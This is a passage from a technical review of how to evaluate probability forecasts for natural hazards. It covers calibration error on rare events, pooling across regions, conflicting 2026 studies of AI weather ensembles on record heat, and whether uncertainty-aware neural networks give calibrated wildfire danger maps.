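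*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that extending this guarantee to every possible decision rule makes the cutoff measure harder to estimate, and proposes another measure that avoids this trade-off. The extension matters little for hazards, because hardly anyone would protect a site at a forecast of 20% but not at 50%. None of these newer measures solves the problem of rare events, because they all measure error in units of probability. A forecast of zero for an event with a base rate of 0.001 therefore still looks nearly perfect.

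### The argument for ECE in fire prediction

Kumar, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Has the Deep Neural Network learned the Stochastic Process?*, argue that ECE has an advantage for random processes such as the spread of fire. The same fire in the same wind could burn in many ways, but the record contains only one. A good model should learn how often each cell would burn across all of these possible outcomes. Kumar and colleagues argue that ECE can test this from the single observed outcome, and that proper scores such as the Brier score are less suitable because they penalise uncertain forecasts.

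They tested the idea with simulated fires on grids of 64 by 64 cells. A cell that had received enough heat caught fire with a set probability, which let them control the randomness. They trained networks at five levels of randomness, from none to a 20% chance that a heated cell would fail to ignite, and tested each network at all five levels. ECE was clearly lowest when the training and test levels matched. The Brier score showed this pattern only partly, and a measure of discrimination did not show it at all. When they forecast further ahead, the matched network's ECE stayed low while its Brier score got worse.

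The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the argument does. If a cell has a true 30% chance of burning, a forecast of x has an expected Brier score of (x − 0.3)² + 0.21. The 0.21 is a penalty for uncertainty, but it is the same for every model tested on that cell. Two models' expected scores differ only because of how close each forecast is to 0.3, so the Brier score does reward learning the random process. It is misleading only when someone compares scores across tests with different amounts of randomness, such as between levels or between near and distant times.

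A model can have a low ECE even if it has completely failed to learn the process. Suppose half the cells have a 90% chance of burning and half have a 10% chance. A map that assigns 50% to every cell has an ECE of zero, apart from chance variation, although it contains no information about how fire spreads. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, against 0.09 for the true probabilities. Kumar and colleagues describe a low ECE as necessary but not sufficient. They found that it barely separated strong networks from weak ones, and they recommend using it with other measures.

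Kumar and colleagues' test on real fires is also affected by the rare-event problem. They took a published network that predicts where US wildfires will burn the next day, and grouped the test fires by how much the burning area overlapped from one day to the next. In the group with the least overlap, the network found only 2.8% of the burning cells, but its ECE was 0.005, among the lowest of any group. They take this as a sign that ECE measures something the other scores miss, but a simpler explanation is that these fires were often small. The group's Brier score was 0.007, which suggests that well under 1% of the cells burned. If so, a forecast of zero everywhere would have had a similar ECE.

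They also compared five networks on these data. AR-NCA had the lowest ECE, 0.0012. A U-Net, a standard design for labelling images, had an ECE of 0.0023 but the best Brier score and discrimination. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking ECE first and rejecting models that do badly. Both networks would pass this check, and the U-Net would then be the better choice, because recalibration can often reduce a small calibration error but cannot improve discrimination.

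A calibration measure is still useful because a rising Brier score can mean either that a model is failing or that the future has become harder to predict, and the measure helps to tell which. The miscalibration term of the CORP split also helps with this, and the discrimination term would reveal the flaw in the map that gives a probability of 50% everywhere.

### What to publish with an ECE

Anyone who publishes an ECE for hazard forecasts should also give:

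- the binning rule, the number of cases and events, and whether the ECE concerns the event or the top label
- the base rate, and the ECE that a constant forecast of the base rate and a forecast of zero would get on the same cases
- the ECE that calibrated forecasts would get by chance, allowing for related cells and days
- a reliability diagram with an uncertainty band, on logarithmic axes if the event is rare
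- the forecast-to-observed ratio, overall and for separate ranges of the forecast, and the calibration slope and intercept
- the Brier score with its CORP split, and a measure of discrimination such as the area under the ROC curve

Dimitriadis and colleagues also recommend the Murphy curve, a diagram that shows how well the forecasts would have served users with different cost-loss ratios. For a user with ratio θ who acts when the forecast exceeds θ, each false alarm adds a penalty of 2θ and each missed event adds 2(1 − θ). The curve's height at θ is the average of these penalties over all cases, and the area under the curve equals the Brier score. A forecast whose curve is lower than another's everywhere is the better choice for every user.

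For hazards, the left end of the curve matters most. In the flood record, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 would protect in the 300 cases with forecasts of 3% or more, and suffer the four floods that followed forecasts of 1%. This would cost 300 × 0.02 + 4 = 10 times the loss from one flood, whereas protecting in all 400 cases would cost 8 times that loss. The user would have been better off without the forecasts, even though their ECE with five bins was only 0.0055.

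## Checking regions, seasons and extreme events separately

Reliability diagrams and single-number measures usually describe a whole record, so forecasts can pass these checks while overstating the risk in one region and understating it in another. Splitting the record into groups exposes such errors, but only if the groups depend on things the forecaster could have known when making the forecast. Three 2026 studies of AI weather models seem to disagree about extremes, partly because one grouped its cases by what happened afterwards.

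### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a flood centre gives a 30% chance of flooding 1,000 times on the coast and 1,000 times in the hills.

| Region | Forecast | Cases | Floods | Observed frequency | Forecast-to-observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.30 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Hills | 0.30 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.30 | 2,000 | 600 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across both regions, floods followed 30% of the forecasts, so the pooled forecasts meet the formal definition of calibration. Their point lies exactly on the diagonal and their ECE is zero. But hardly anyone who uses the forecasts lives in both regions. On the coast, someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 pays for protection that isn't worthwhile, while in the hills, someone with a ratio of 0.35 goes without protection that would be worthwhile.

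The pooled frequency is an average of the regional frequencies, weighted by the number of cases, so the errors cancel only for this mix of cases. If the hills supplied three-quarters of next year's forecasts, floods would follow 35% of them, and the forecasts would look too low even though they had not changed.

If 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time in every region, they also do so in the pooled record. So if the pooled forecasts are miscalibrated, the forecasts for at least one group must be too. Good calibration in the pooled record is only weak evidence that the forecasts for any particular group are well calibrated, because averaging can hide errors in individual groups.

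The same reasoning applies to seasons, times of day and lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). If a forecaster states the true probability of an event given everything known at the time, the forecasts will be calibrated in any group that an evaluator forms from that knowledge. The evaluator can also group cases by the forecast itself, but not by the outcome.

### When differences in local climate pass for skill

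Pooling can also make forecasts seem to discriminate better than they do. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather from day to day. Temperatures vary around a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero. Each day's forecast is an ensemble of 100 random draws from the island's own climate, so it contains no information about that day.

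If α is 1, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cool one. On each island separately, the forecasts have a Brier skill score of about zero and an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5. When the islands are pooled, the base rate is 50%, so a constant reference forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The island forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13, which gives a skill score of about 0.47, and the area under the curve rises to 0.84. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and found that the apparent skill increased as the difference between the two climates grew.

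These forecasts are calibrated, and the difference between the islands can help someone decide where to build, but it doesn't help anyone on either island decide on which days to take precautions. A wildfire model could likewise get a high area under the curve by learning that shrubland burns more often than desert.

Pooling locations can make real forecasts score much higher. Hamill and Juras scored research forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no forecasts and 0 for random ones. Pooling every location gave about 0.415. Dividing the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell, and averaging the groups' scores, gave about 0.28. The pooled score gave the most weight to wet places, where the forecasts were best.

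They suggest either averaging scores across groups with similar climates, as in that example, or defining the event by the local climate. A temperature above the local 95th percentile has the same base rate everywhere, so differences between places can't add to the score. However, this changes the question, because a day that is unusually hot for a cool district may harm nobody there. They also advise checking that a forecast based only on local climate scores zero, as expected, before scoring the real one.

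### How finely to split

Each split leaves fewer events per group. Suppose the flood centre's record contains 240 independent floods. Four regions and four seasons make 16 groups with an average of 15 floods each. According to the earlier table, about 10 forecast events are enough to detect a true frequency of twice the forecast, but 36 are needed to detect one of one and a half times the forecast. With 16 groups, the centre could detect only large errors. Splitting by region alone leaves about 60 floods per group, which is enough to detect the smaller error.

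Splitting by lead time leaves many more floods in each group than splitting by region or season. If the centre issues forecasts one, three and five days ahead, each of the 240 floods appears in all three groups.

It is sensible to split the forecasts by region, season and lead time one at a time, and to combine these splits only for a physical reason, such as spring snowmelt in the hills. The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results. If a group has too few events, it is best to merge it with one that has a similar climate rather than a similar error.

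With 16 groups, as with many points on a reliability diagram, at least one may well look bad by chance. A single test of all the groups avoids this. For each group, the evaluator squares the difference between the number of floods observed and the number forecast, divides by the number forecast, and then adds up the results. If floods are rare and independent and the forecasts are calibrated, the total should be about 16 and will exceed 26 only 5% of the time. If floods cluster, the evaluator should divide the total by the design effect before comparing it with these values.

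Maps of regional error also tend to draw attention to the smallest groups, where chance variation is greatest. One simple correction is to add the same number of events, say 10, to both the forecast and observed totals. The ratio for a region with 6 floods forecast and 2 observed then falls from 3 to 16/12, or 1.33, while the ratio for a region with 600 forecast and 200 observed falls only to 2.90.

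### Three studies of AI weather ensembles

AI weather models are trained on decades of past weather and can produce a large ensemble quickly. They are usually compared with the IFS ensemble, ECMWF's operational physics-based system.

In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems: Google DeepMind's GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, and Google Research's NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. They ran AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM themselves, but used GenCast forecasts from an operational version of the model.

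One evaluation used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each ensemble as the bounds of a 90% interval and measured coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside. The main test used forecasts of temperature and 12-hour precipitation five days ahead, from 2022 to 2024. In most cases, fewer than 90% of outcomes fell inside the intervals. Coverage also differed by region. GenCast's temperature intervals had better coverage over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM's had the opposite pattern.

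Asch and colleagues then kept only the days when the outcome exceeded the local 95th percentile for that date. Coverage was worse on these days for every model and both variables, and they concluded that the models do not correctly represent the likelihood of extremes.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, from Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). They set thresholds for each map cell, month and hour from the climate of 1979 to 2017, and counted anything above the maximum for that period as a record. They also tested EMOS, a statistical correction of the IFS ensemble.

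They report the ratio of observed to forecast events. The table inverts this ratio for forecasts three days ahead, so a value below 1 means that fewer events were forecast than observed.

| Forecast | Above the 90th percentile | Above the record |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| IFS ensemble after EMOS | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| WeatherNext 2 | close to 1 | 1.03 |
| WeatherGen | 1.04 to 1.06 | 1.04 to 1.06 |

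The IFS ensemble's probabilities for record heat added up to about two-thirds of the number of records that occurred. The totals for WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen were within a few per cent of that number. Their Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than the IFS ensemble's. The advantage varied by region, and WeatherGen's fell to 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also studied 2022 but looked at more extreme events. It compared the IFS ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and three research models: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The records came from 1979 to 2021. The most extreme of the main thresholds was two standard deviations beyond the record, where the standard deviation measures how much each month's maximum varies from year to year.

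At that threshold, two days ahead, all four AI models scored 55% to 62% better than the IFS ensemble on a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible temperature threshold, and this version counts only temperatures beyond the chosen threshold. But none of the AI models had a ratio near 1. Only 28 cases passed the threshold, where a case is one cell at one time. The last column multiplies 28 by the ratio, ignoring small differences in cell area.

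| Forecast | Forecast-to-observed ratio | Approximate cases forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 8.31 | 233 |
| GenCast-mini | 2.52 | 71 |
| U-Cast | 2.22 | 62 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.68 | 19 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 | 18 |

The IFS ensemble forecast records too rarely in one study and extreme records eight times too often in the other. WeatherGen's probabilities looked trustworthy in one study, but its intervals looked too narrow in another.

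### Why perfect forecasts fail on observed extremes

Suppose temperature follows the same normal distribution every day, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster correctly states it each day. The 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645, and its upper end is the 95th percentile. Every outcome above that percentile therefore lies outside the interval, so coverage on these extremes is zero even though the forecast distribution is correct.

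A forecaster who can predict some of the daily variation covers more of the observed extremes, because the interval moves up when heat is likely, but coverage on those extremes still stays below 90%. The table shows this coverage for perfect forecasts when both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the temperature are normally distributed.

| Share of the variance the forecaster can predict | Coverage of all outcomes | Coverage of the highest 5% |
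|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% |
| One-third | 90% | 49% |
| Four-fifths | 90% | 78% |

A well-calibrated model should therefore cover less than 90% of observed extremes, and how much less depends on how predictable the weather is. The lower coverage that Asch and colleagues found on extremes doesn't show that the models' uncertainty estimates are wrong for those events. After they applied a correction, overall coverage was almost exactly 90% but coverage of extremes was still lower, which could result solely from selecting cases where the outcome was extreme.

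Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that choosing which cases to score by their outcome can reverse the ranking of forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster always gave the best possible single-value forecast, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it every time. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

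Forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody checks the exaggerated forecast if the disaster doesn't happen. Lerch and colleagues give the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but the country's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

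The apparent error also grows with the severity of the selected outcomes. In the example with the fixed normal distribution, the best single-value forecast is always 0. Outcomes above 1 average 1.53 and outcomes above 2 average 2.37, so this forecast seems to underpredict more as the threshold rises. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this happens to any ideal forecast of the average. Zhang and colleagues had claimed that AI models have a structural limit near past records, partly because errors grew with the size of the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues use their result to question that claim.

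An evaluator can study extremes without this problem by fixing a threshold in advance and keeping every case, including those where the forecast probability was high and the event didn't happen. Both October studies compute their ratios this way. For intervals, the evaluator can pick days when the forecast was extreme, such as those when the ensemble's median was above the local 95th percentile. A perfect forecast's 90% intervals then contain 90% of outcomes again.

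To check forecasts of how severe extremes will be, an evaluator can compare the outcomes above a threshold with the part of the forecast distribution above the same threshold. Wessel and colleagues did this for temperature at each of their thresholds. The largest gap between the expected and actual cumulative frequencies was less than 0.02 for both AI models, so their forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed the threshold were also well calibrated overall.

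They also report the share of observed records that were hotter than every ensemble member, a measure that does select on the outcome. This share was 39–45% for the IFS ensemble, 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–16% for EMOS. EMOS matches the AI models on this measure, but it also forecast 39% too many records, and a forecast that exaggerates heat will miss fewer of the records that occur.

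### Small ensembles make intervals too narrow

A perfect ensemble can also fail a coverage test because it has too few members. For example, 25 members sorted from coldest to warmest divide the temperature scale into 26 parts. If the real weather behaves like one more member, it has a 1 in 26 chance of falling in each part, including the parts below the coldest member and above the warmest.

The most common way to calculate percentiles, the default in much statistical software, puts the lowest member at 0%, the highest at 100% and the others at equal steps between them. With 25 members, the 5th percentile is then one-fifth of the way from the second-lowest member to the third. The members divide the range of possible outcomes into 26 equally likely parts. About 2.2 of these lie below the 5th percentile, so the outcome falls there 8.5% of the time instead of 5%. The same happens above the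 95th percentile, so the range between the two percentiles covers about 83% of outcomes instead of 90%.

For M members, this method gives an expected coverage of about

0.9 × (M − 1)/(M + 1)

| Members | System in Asch and colleagues' study | Expected coverage if the ensemble is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | AIFS-ENS | 83% |
| 51 | NeuralGCM | 87% |
| 52 or 56 | GenCast | 87% |

Another standard method also interpolates between members but places the percentiles further out. With 25 members, its 5th percentile is three-tenths of the way from the lowest member to the second-lowest, and coverage is about 90%. Asch and colleagues say they interpolated linearly between members, which fits either method, but don't name the formula. If they used the common default, the calculation rather than the model would account for about 7 percentage points of any shortfall in coverage for AIFS-ENS, and about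 3 points for the other two systems.

Small ensemble size can't explain the differences between the forecast-to-observed ratios in the October studies. The share of members above a threshold is right on average for a perfect ensemble of any size, so having few members doesn't bias the ratio.

An evaluator can allow for selection and ensemble size by treating one member as the real outcome and forming the interval from the rest. Repeating this for every member and date shows what coverage a perfect ensemble with one fewer member would have, overall and on extremes. The evaluator can then compare the real coverage with those figures instead of with 90%.

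### Records and extreme records

Van Velthoven and colleagues' check covers about 4.8 million land cases. In ERA5, the dataset they used as the main record of outcomes, 5,129 of these cases are heat records, but only 28 exceed the old record by two standard deviations, their most extreme threshold. Several of the 28 could come from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave.

Suppose the design effect is 5. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast 19 and 18 cases, which are then each about one standard error below 28, so their low ratios could easily be due to chance. U-Cast and GenCast-mini are about two standard errors too high, which is borderline. The IFS ensemble is six standard errors too high, so chance is unlikely to explain its surplus.

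But the surplus is only about 205 cases out of 4.8 million, so it could come from a very small part of the map. A single cell with a strong warm bias could produce all of it, if the ensemble forecast an extreme record there at 29% of the 710 times in the study. The ratio of 8.31 could therefore occur even if forecasts of extreme records were good almost everywhere else. A map of forecast and observed totals would show whether the surplus comes from a few cells.

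The surplus also helps to explain how models with poor ratios can have much better scores. The scores are relative to the IFS ensemble, and they penalise it for forecasting extreme records that didn't happen. On the 28 cases that did happen, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 17.9% worse than the IFS ensemble's, but including only cases that happened favours a forecast that exaggerates. The results show that WeatherNext 2 was the better forecast of these events overall, but not that its probabilities were calibrated.

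The studies also differ in the time of day they cover. Wessel and colleagues' three-day forecasts are for midnight UTC, when it is night over most land, while Van Velthoven and colleagues combined midnight and noon. Wessel and colleagues found that the IFS ensemble was much better calibrated by day, so its ratio of 0.68 mainly describes its less well calibrated nighttime forecasts.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

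Asch and colleagues took their temperature outcomes from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather. Wessel and colleagues took theirs from HRES-fc0, the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. None of the studies relied mainly on thermometer readings for these outcomes. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both combine observations with a weather model, but HRES-fc0 used a newer model in 2022 and had a finer resolution, about 9 km compared with 31 km for ERA5.

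ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who used a coarser grid and a later baseline and left out Antarctica, found more heat records in ERA5 (5,129) than in HRES-fc0 (3,514). Which dataset has more heat records therefore depends on the design of the study.

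Changing only the dataset that forecasts are checked against can reverse their ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared two single-value forecasts, made two days ahead, for the heat records that ERA5 shows for 2020. Against ERA5 temperatures, GraphCast, an AI model trained on ERA5, had a typical error of 1.42 °C, and ECMWF's high-resolution forecast had one of 2.27 °C. Against HRES-fc0 temperatures for the same cases, GraphCast's error was 1.40 °C and the ECMWF forecast's was 0.87 °C.

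The ensemble results also depended on the reference dataset. Over all temperatures two days ahead, all four AI models had a better CRPS than the IFS ensemble when ERA5 was the reference. When HRES-fc0 was the reference, the three research models were 43% to 61% worse than the IFS ensemble, and only WeatherNext 2 was still better. Its developers had adjusted it to HRES-fc0 after training it on ERA5. A model can learn the peculiarities of its training dataset, which improves its score when it is checked against that dataset.

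Differences in reference data probably explain much of the conflict over GenCast. When Wessel and colleagues repeated their analysis with ERA5 as the reference, the results for WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 changed. Their spread had matched their errors well against HRES-fc0, but against ERA5 it was much too small, and about as poor as the IFS ensemble's. Asch and colleagues compared the operational version of GenCast with ERA5, so we should expect them to find its intervals too narrow. The same may be true of AIFS-ENS, which ECMWF adjusted to its operational data. A mismatch with ERA5 can't explain the results for NeuralGCM, which learned from ERA5.

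If the totals above hold for forecasts three days ahead, using ERA5 would also raise every ratio for records in Wessel and colleagues' study by about 28%. WeatherNext 2 would go from 1.03 to about 1.3, and the IFS ensemble from 0.68 to about 0.87, which would be closer to calibration. These estimates are rough because the totals aren't weighted by cell area, but the IFS ensemble did have the better Brier score for records against ERA5 at that lead time.

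The choice of dataset does not explain the IFS ensemble's surplus of extreme records. HRES-fc0 has 21 such records on Van Velthoven and colleagues' map, fewer than the 28 in ERA5, so using it instead of ERA5 would make the ratio even higher.

### What remains in dispute

Weather station measurements offer a way to choose between the two datasets. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 stations, and both AI models again beat the IFS ensemble. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. This supports the claim that the AI models forecast record heat better, but it doesn't settle whether their probabilities are calibrated, because the study gives no forecast-to-observed ratios for the stations. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, a much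 larger share than on the map. The temperature at a station can reach extremes that the average over a map cell does not, so a probability that is right for the cell may be too low for a particular town.

The ratios near 1 could also result from errors that cancel out. Wessel and colleagues break down Brier scores by region but calculate their ratios over all land together, so overforecasting on one continent could offset underforecasting on another. Neither October study includes a reliability diagram for the probability of a record, so WeatherNext 2's forecasts of a 5% chance of record heat could still be too high and its forecasts of a 50% chance too low.

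It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond heat in 2022, the only year for which either October study tested ensembles of current models. The evidence for wind is less encouraging. Van Velthoven and colleagues found ratios of 5.32 for WeatherNext 2 and 6.85 for GenCast-mini ten days ahead, at the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, based on 200 cases. Neither October study has results for extreme rain, and Asch and colleagues chose the cases in their test of it by their outcome.

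## Whether uncertainty-aware neural networks are better calibrated

The AI weather systems in the previous section simulate many possible states of the weather and count them. A typical network for fire danger gives a single probability for each case, and researchers have tried to improve that probability by making the network estimate its own uncertainty. In the most detailed study of fire danger, adding uncertainty estimates cut the calibration error by up to two-thirds, but a third of the cases in the sample were fires. Studies of fire spread give much less encouraging results. All of these results come from research models, not operational systems.

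### Four ways to produce the probability

A plain network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the same inputs always give the same probability. Kondylatos and colleagues compared a plain network with four methods that produce many probabilities for each case and average them.

Bayes by Backpropagation, a way to train a Bayesian neural network, replaces each weight with a bell curve. Training adjusts the mean and spread of each curve to fit past fires, with a penalty for moving the curves far from a starting assumption called the prior. A forecast then takes four steps:

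1. For each weight, draw a random value from its curve.
2. Run the network with these weights to get a probability of fire.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2, in this study 50 times.
4. Average the 50 probabilities to get the forecast. Their variance is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout produces varied forecasts by switching off neurons at random. Many researchers use dropout only during training, to limit overfitting, but this method keeps it on when making forecasts too. The study ran each case 50 times with different neurons switched off, and calculated the average and variance as before.

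A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The study used ten. The forecast is the average of their probabilities, and the variance of those probabilities again measures epistemic uncertainty.

Learned label noise is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. For each class, "fire" and "no fire", the network outputs a score and the spread of the noise around it. It can learn a large spread for conditions that only sometimes led to a fire. The software draws 1,000 sets of noisy scores, converts each set into a probability and averages the probabilities. Their variance is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

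The noise method can also be combined with any of the other three. With Bayes by Backpropagation, for example, each of the 50 sets of weights gets its own 1,000 noise draws. The variance between the averages of the 50 sets is the epistemic part, the average variance within each set is the aleatoric part, and the two add up exactly to the total variance.

Suppose three draws of any kind give fire probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The forecast is their average, 0.79, and their variance is 0.043. Someone deciding whether to send a fire crew would compare 0.79 with their cost-loss ratio. The variance doesn't show whether fires follow 79% of such forecasts.

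### Why averaging helps overconfident networks

An overfitted network gives extreme probabilities partly because of chance in its training. Chance will often affect a network with a different random start differently. If the three probabilities above come from three networks, two give a fire a probability close to 1 and the third gives a lower one, so the average is less extreme than the first two. If all three networks gave 0.98, the average would also be 0.98. Averaging therefore lowers confidence mainly where an extreme value depended on chance in training.

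Averaging also guarantees a better Brier score than the members' average score. For any single case,

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the members − variance of the members' probabilities

In the example, the improvement is 0.043 whether or not a fire happens. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) applies the same relationship to El Niño prediction.

Despite this guarantee, the best member may still score better than the ensemble, and a better Brier score need not mean better calibration. Averaging also leaves the general level of the forecasts unchanged, so if every network in an ensemble forecasts three times as many fires as occur, the ensemble does too.

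### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

If the members are already calibrated, averaging their forecasts makes the forecasts worse in one respect. Suppose each day is either calm or windy and either damp or dry, and the four combinations are equally common. Network A forecasts from wind alone, and network B from dryness alone.

| Day | Network A | Network B | Average | Observed fire frequency |
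|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and damp | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Windy and damp | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Calm and dry | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Windy and dry | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both networks are calibrated. When A forecasts 0.40, fires follow 40% of the time, because half of those days are damp, with a fire frequency of 0.30, and half are dry, with a frequency of 0.50. But the average of the two networks' forecasts is too high on the safest days and too low on the most dangerous ones. When it is both windy and dry, the risk is higher than either condition alone would indicate, but the average can't exceed the higher of the two forecasts.

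Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that averaging two or more different calibrated forecasts, with any positive weights, produces a forecast that is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. The result also applies to the networks in a deep ensemble, even though they receive the same inputs, if they are calibrated and their forecasts differ.

The size of the effect depends on how much the networks disagree. Taking the averages in the table at face value gives an expected Brier score of 0.205, but the actual score is 0.195. This difference of 0.010 is twice the average variance between the two networks. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives the same rule for a family of proper scores. The difference would be 0.005 for networks whose probabilities typically vary by 0.05, and 0.08 for networks whose probabilities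 typically vary by 0.20.

Averaging can therefore improve calibration, make forecasts underconfident, or do first one and then the other as the ensemble grows. To fix this, Ranjan and Gneiting adjust the average using a flexible curve, based on the beta distribution, which they fit to past outcomes. The curve can raise a forecast of 0.40 to 0.50 and lower one of 0.20 to 0.10. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends this approach to forecasts of quantities such as rainfall, where the forecast is a full distribution.

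*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found, in theory and in experiments, that averaging calibrated networks lowers their confidence and leaves the ensemble miscalibrated. It recommends calibrating the ensemble instead of its members. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) also stresses the order of averaging and calibration. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) fits one shared correction for all the networks, taking into account its effect on their average.

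Averaging the predictions of several networks is sometimes better than correcting their confidence or doing both. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), averaging improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using a single number. On a dataset of crack paths, applying temperature scaling before averaging gave much worse results than averaging alone. The networks classified simulated mechanical behaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence about hazards.

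### The Mediterranean fire study

Kondylatos and colleagues used Mesogeos data to predict whether a large fire would start in a cell the next day. They trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design for sequences, on 45 days of weather and vegetation data, along with fixed features such as elevation and distance from roads. They kept 2021 and 2022 for testing, as in the standard Mesogeos split.

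The table gives their results for next-day forecasts. Recall is the share of fires that the network flagged, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Label noise | Precision | Recall | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No | 0.784 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.031 |
| Plain network | Yes | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.022 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.773 | 0.023 |
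| Monte Carlo dropout | Yes | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.016 |
| Deep ensemble | No | 0.794 | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.019 |
| Deep ensemble | Yes | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.022 |
| Bayes by Backpropagation | No | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.779 | 0.012 |
| Bayes by Backpropagation | Yes | 0.753 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.010 |

Every uncertainty-aware method had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the plain network. The best result was a fall of 2.1 percentage points, or about two-thirds, which the paper describes as a 2.1% reduction.

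Classification improved less than the F1 scores might suggest. If a third of the test cases were fires, the plain network missed 86 fires per 1,000 cases and raised 68 false alarms, while the best Bayesian network missed 60 and raised 90. Total errors fell only from 154 to 150 because the extra false alarms offset most of the reduction in missed fires. Missing fewer fires may be worth the extra false alarms in fire prevention, but lowering the plain network's threshold for flagging a cell could have a similar effect.

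The supplement details the settings but reports no error bars, repeated training runs or test-set size, though the size can be roughly estimated. Zhao and colleagues trained conventional models on 19,504 Mesogeos cases. If these are all the cases from 2006 to 2019, about 6,200 of the 25,722 remain for the next three years, and perhaps 4,000 of those fall in the two test years. With ten bins and 4,000 independent cases, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 0.01 by chance alone.

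By this estimate, the plain network's ECE of 0.031 indicates real miscalibration, and the best Bayesian network's 0.010 is about as low as the test can measure. But the smaller differences in the table, such as 0.019 against 0.022, could easily be due to chance. Retraining a network from a new random start would also change its scores somewhat, so the order of the methods is uncertain without repeated runs.

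### Whether its danger maps are calibrated

The paper claims that these networks can produce "well-calibrated wildfire danger maps". The evidence doesn't support this if the map's numbers are meant as probabilities of fire.

The main problem is that a third of the sample's cases were fires, so even a network perfectly calibrated on that sample would greatly overestimate the risk on the full map. The study didn't apply the prior-shift correction, and none of the uncertainty methods can correct this, because they are all trained on the same sample.

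A second problem is that the study used top-label ECE, which can miss a bias towards or away from fire. Its reliability diagrams also use the top label, so they start at 0.5 and have the same weakness.

The table contains weak evidence of such a bias. Recall divided by precision equals the number of flagged cases divided by the number of fires. This ratio is 0.95 for the plain network and 1.09 for the Bayesian network with the lowest ECE, which means the Bayesian network flagged 9% more cases than there were fires. This doesn't prove that it overforecasts, because the ratio uses the number of cases with a probability above 0.5, not the sum of the probabilities. A reliability diagram for the probability of fire would show whether it does.

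The training method is a further reason to expect a bias. Kondylatos and colleagues weighted the loss by burned area so that large fires would count for more. Weighting changes the probability that gives the best training score. If a fire counts w times as much as a non-fire, and fires make up a fraction q of similar cases, the best output is

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

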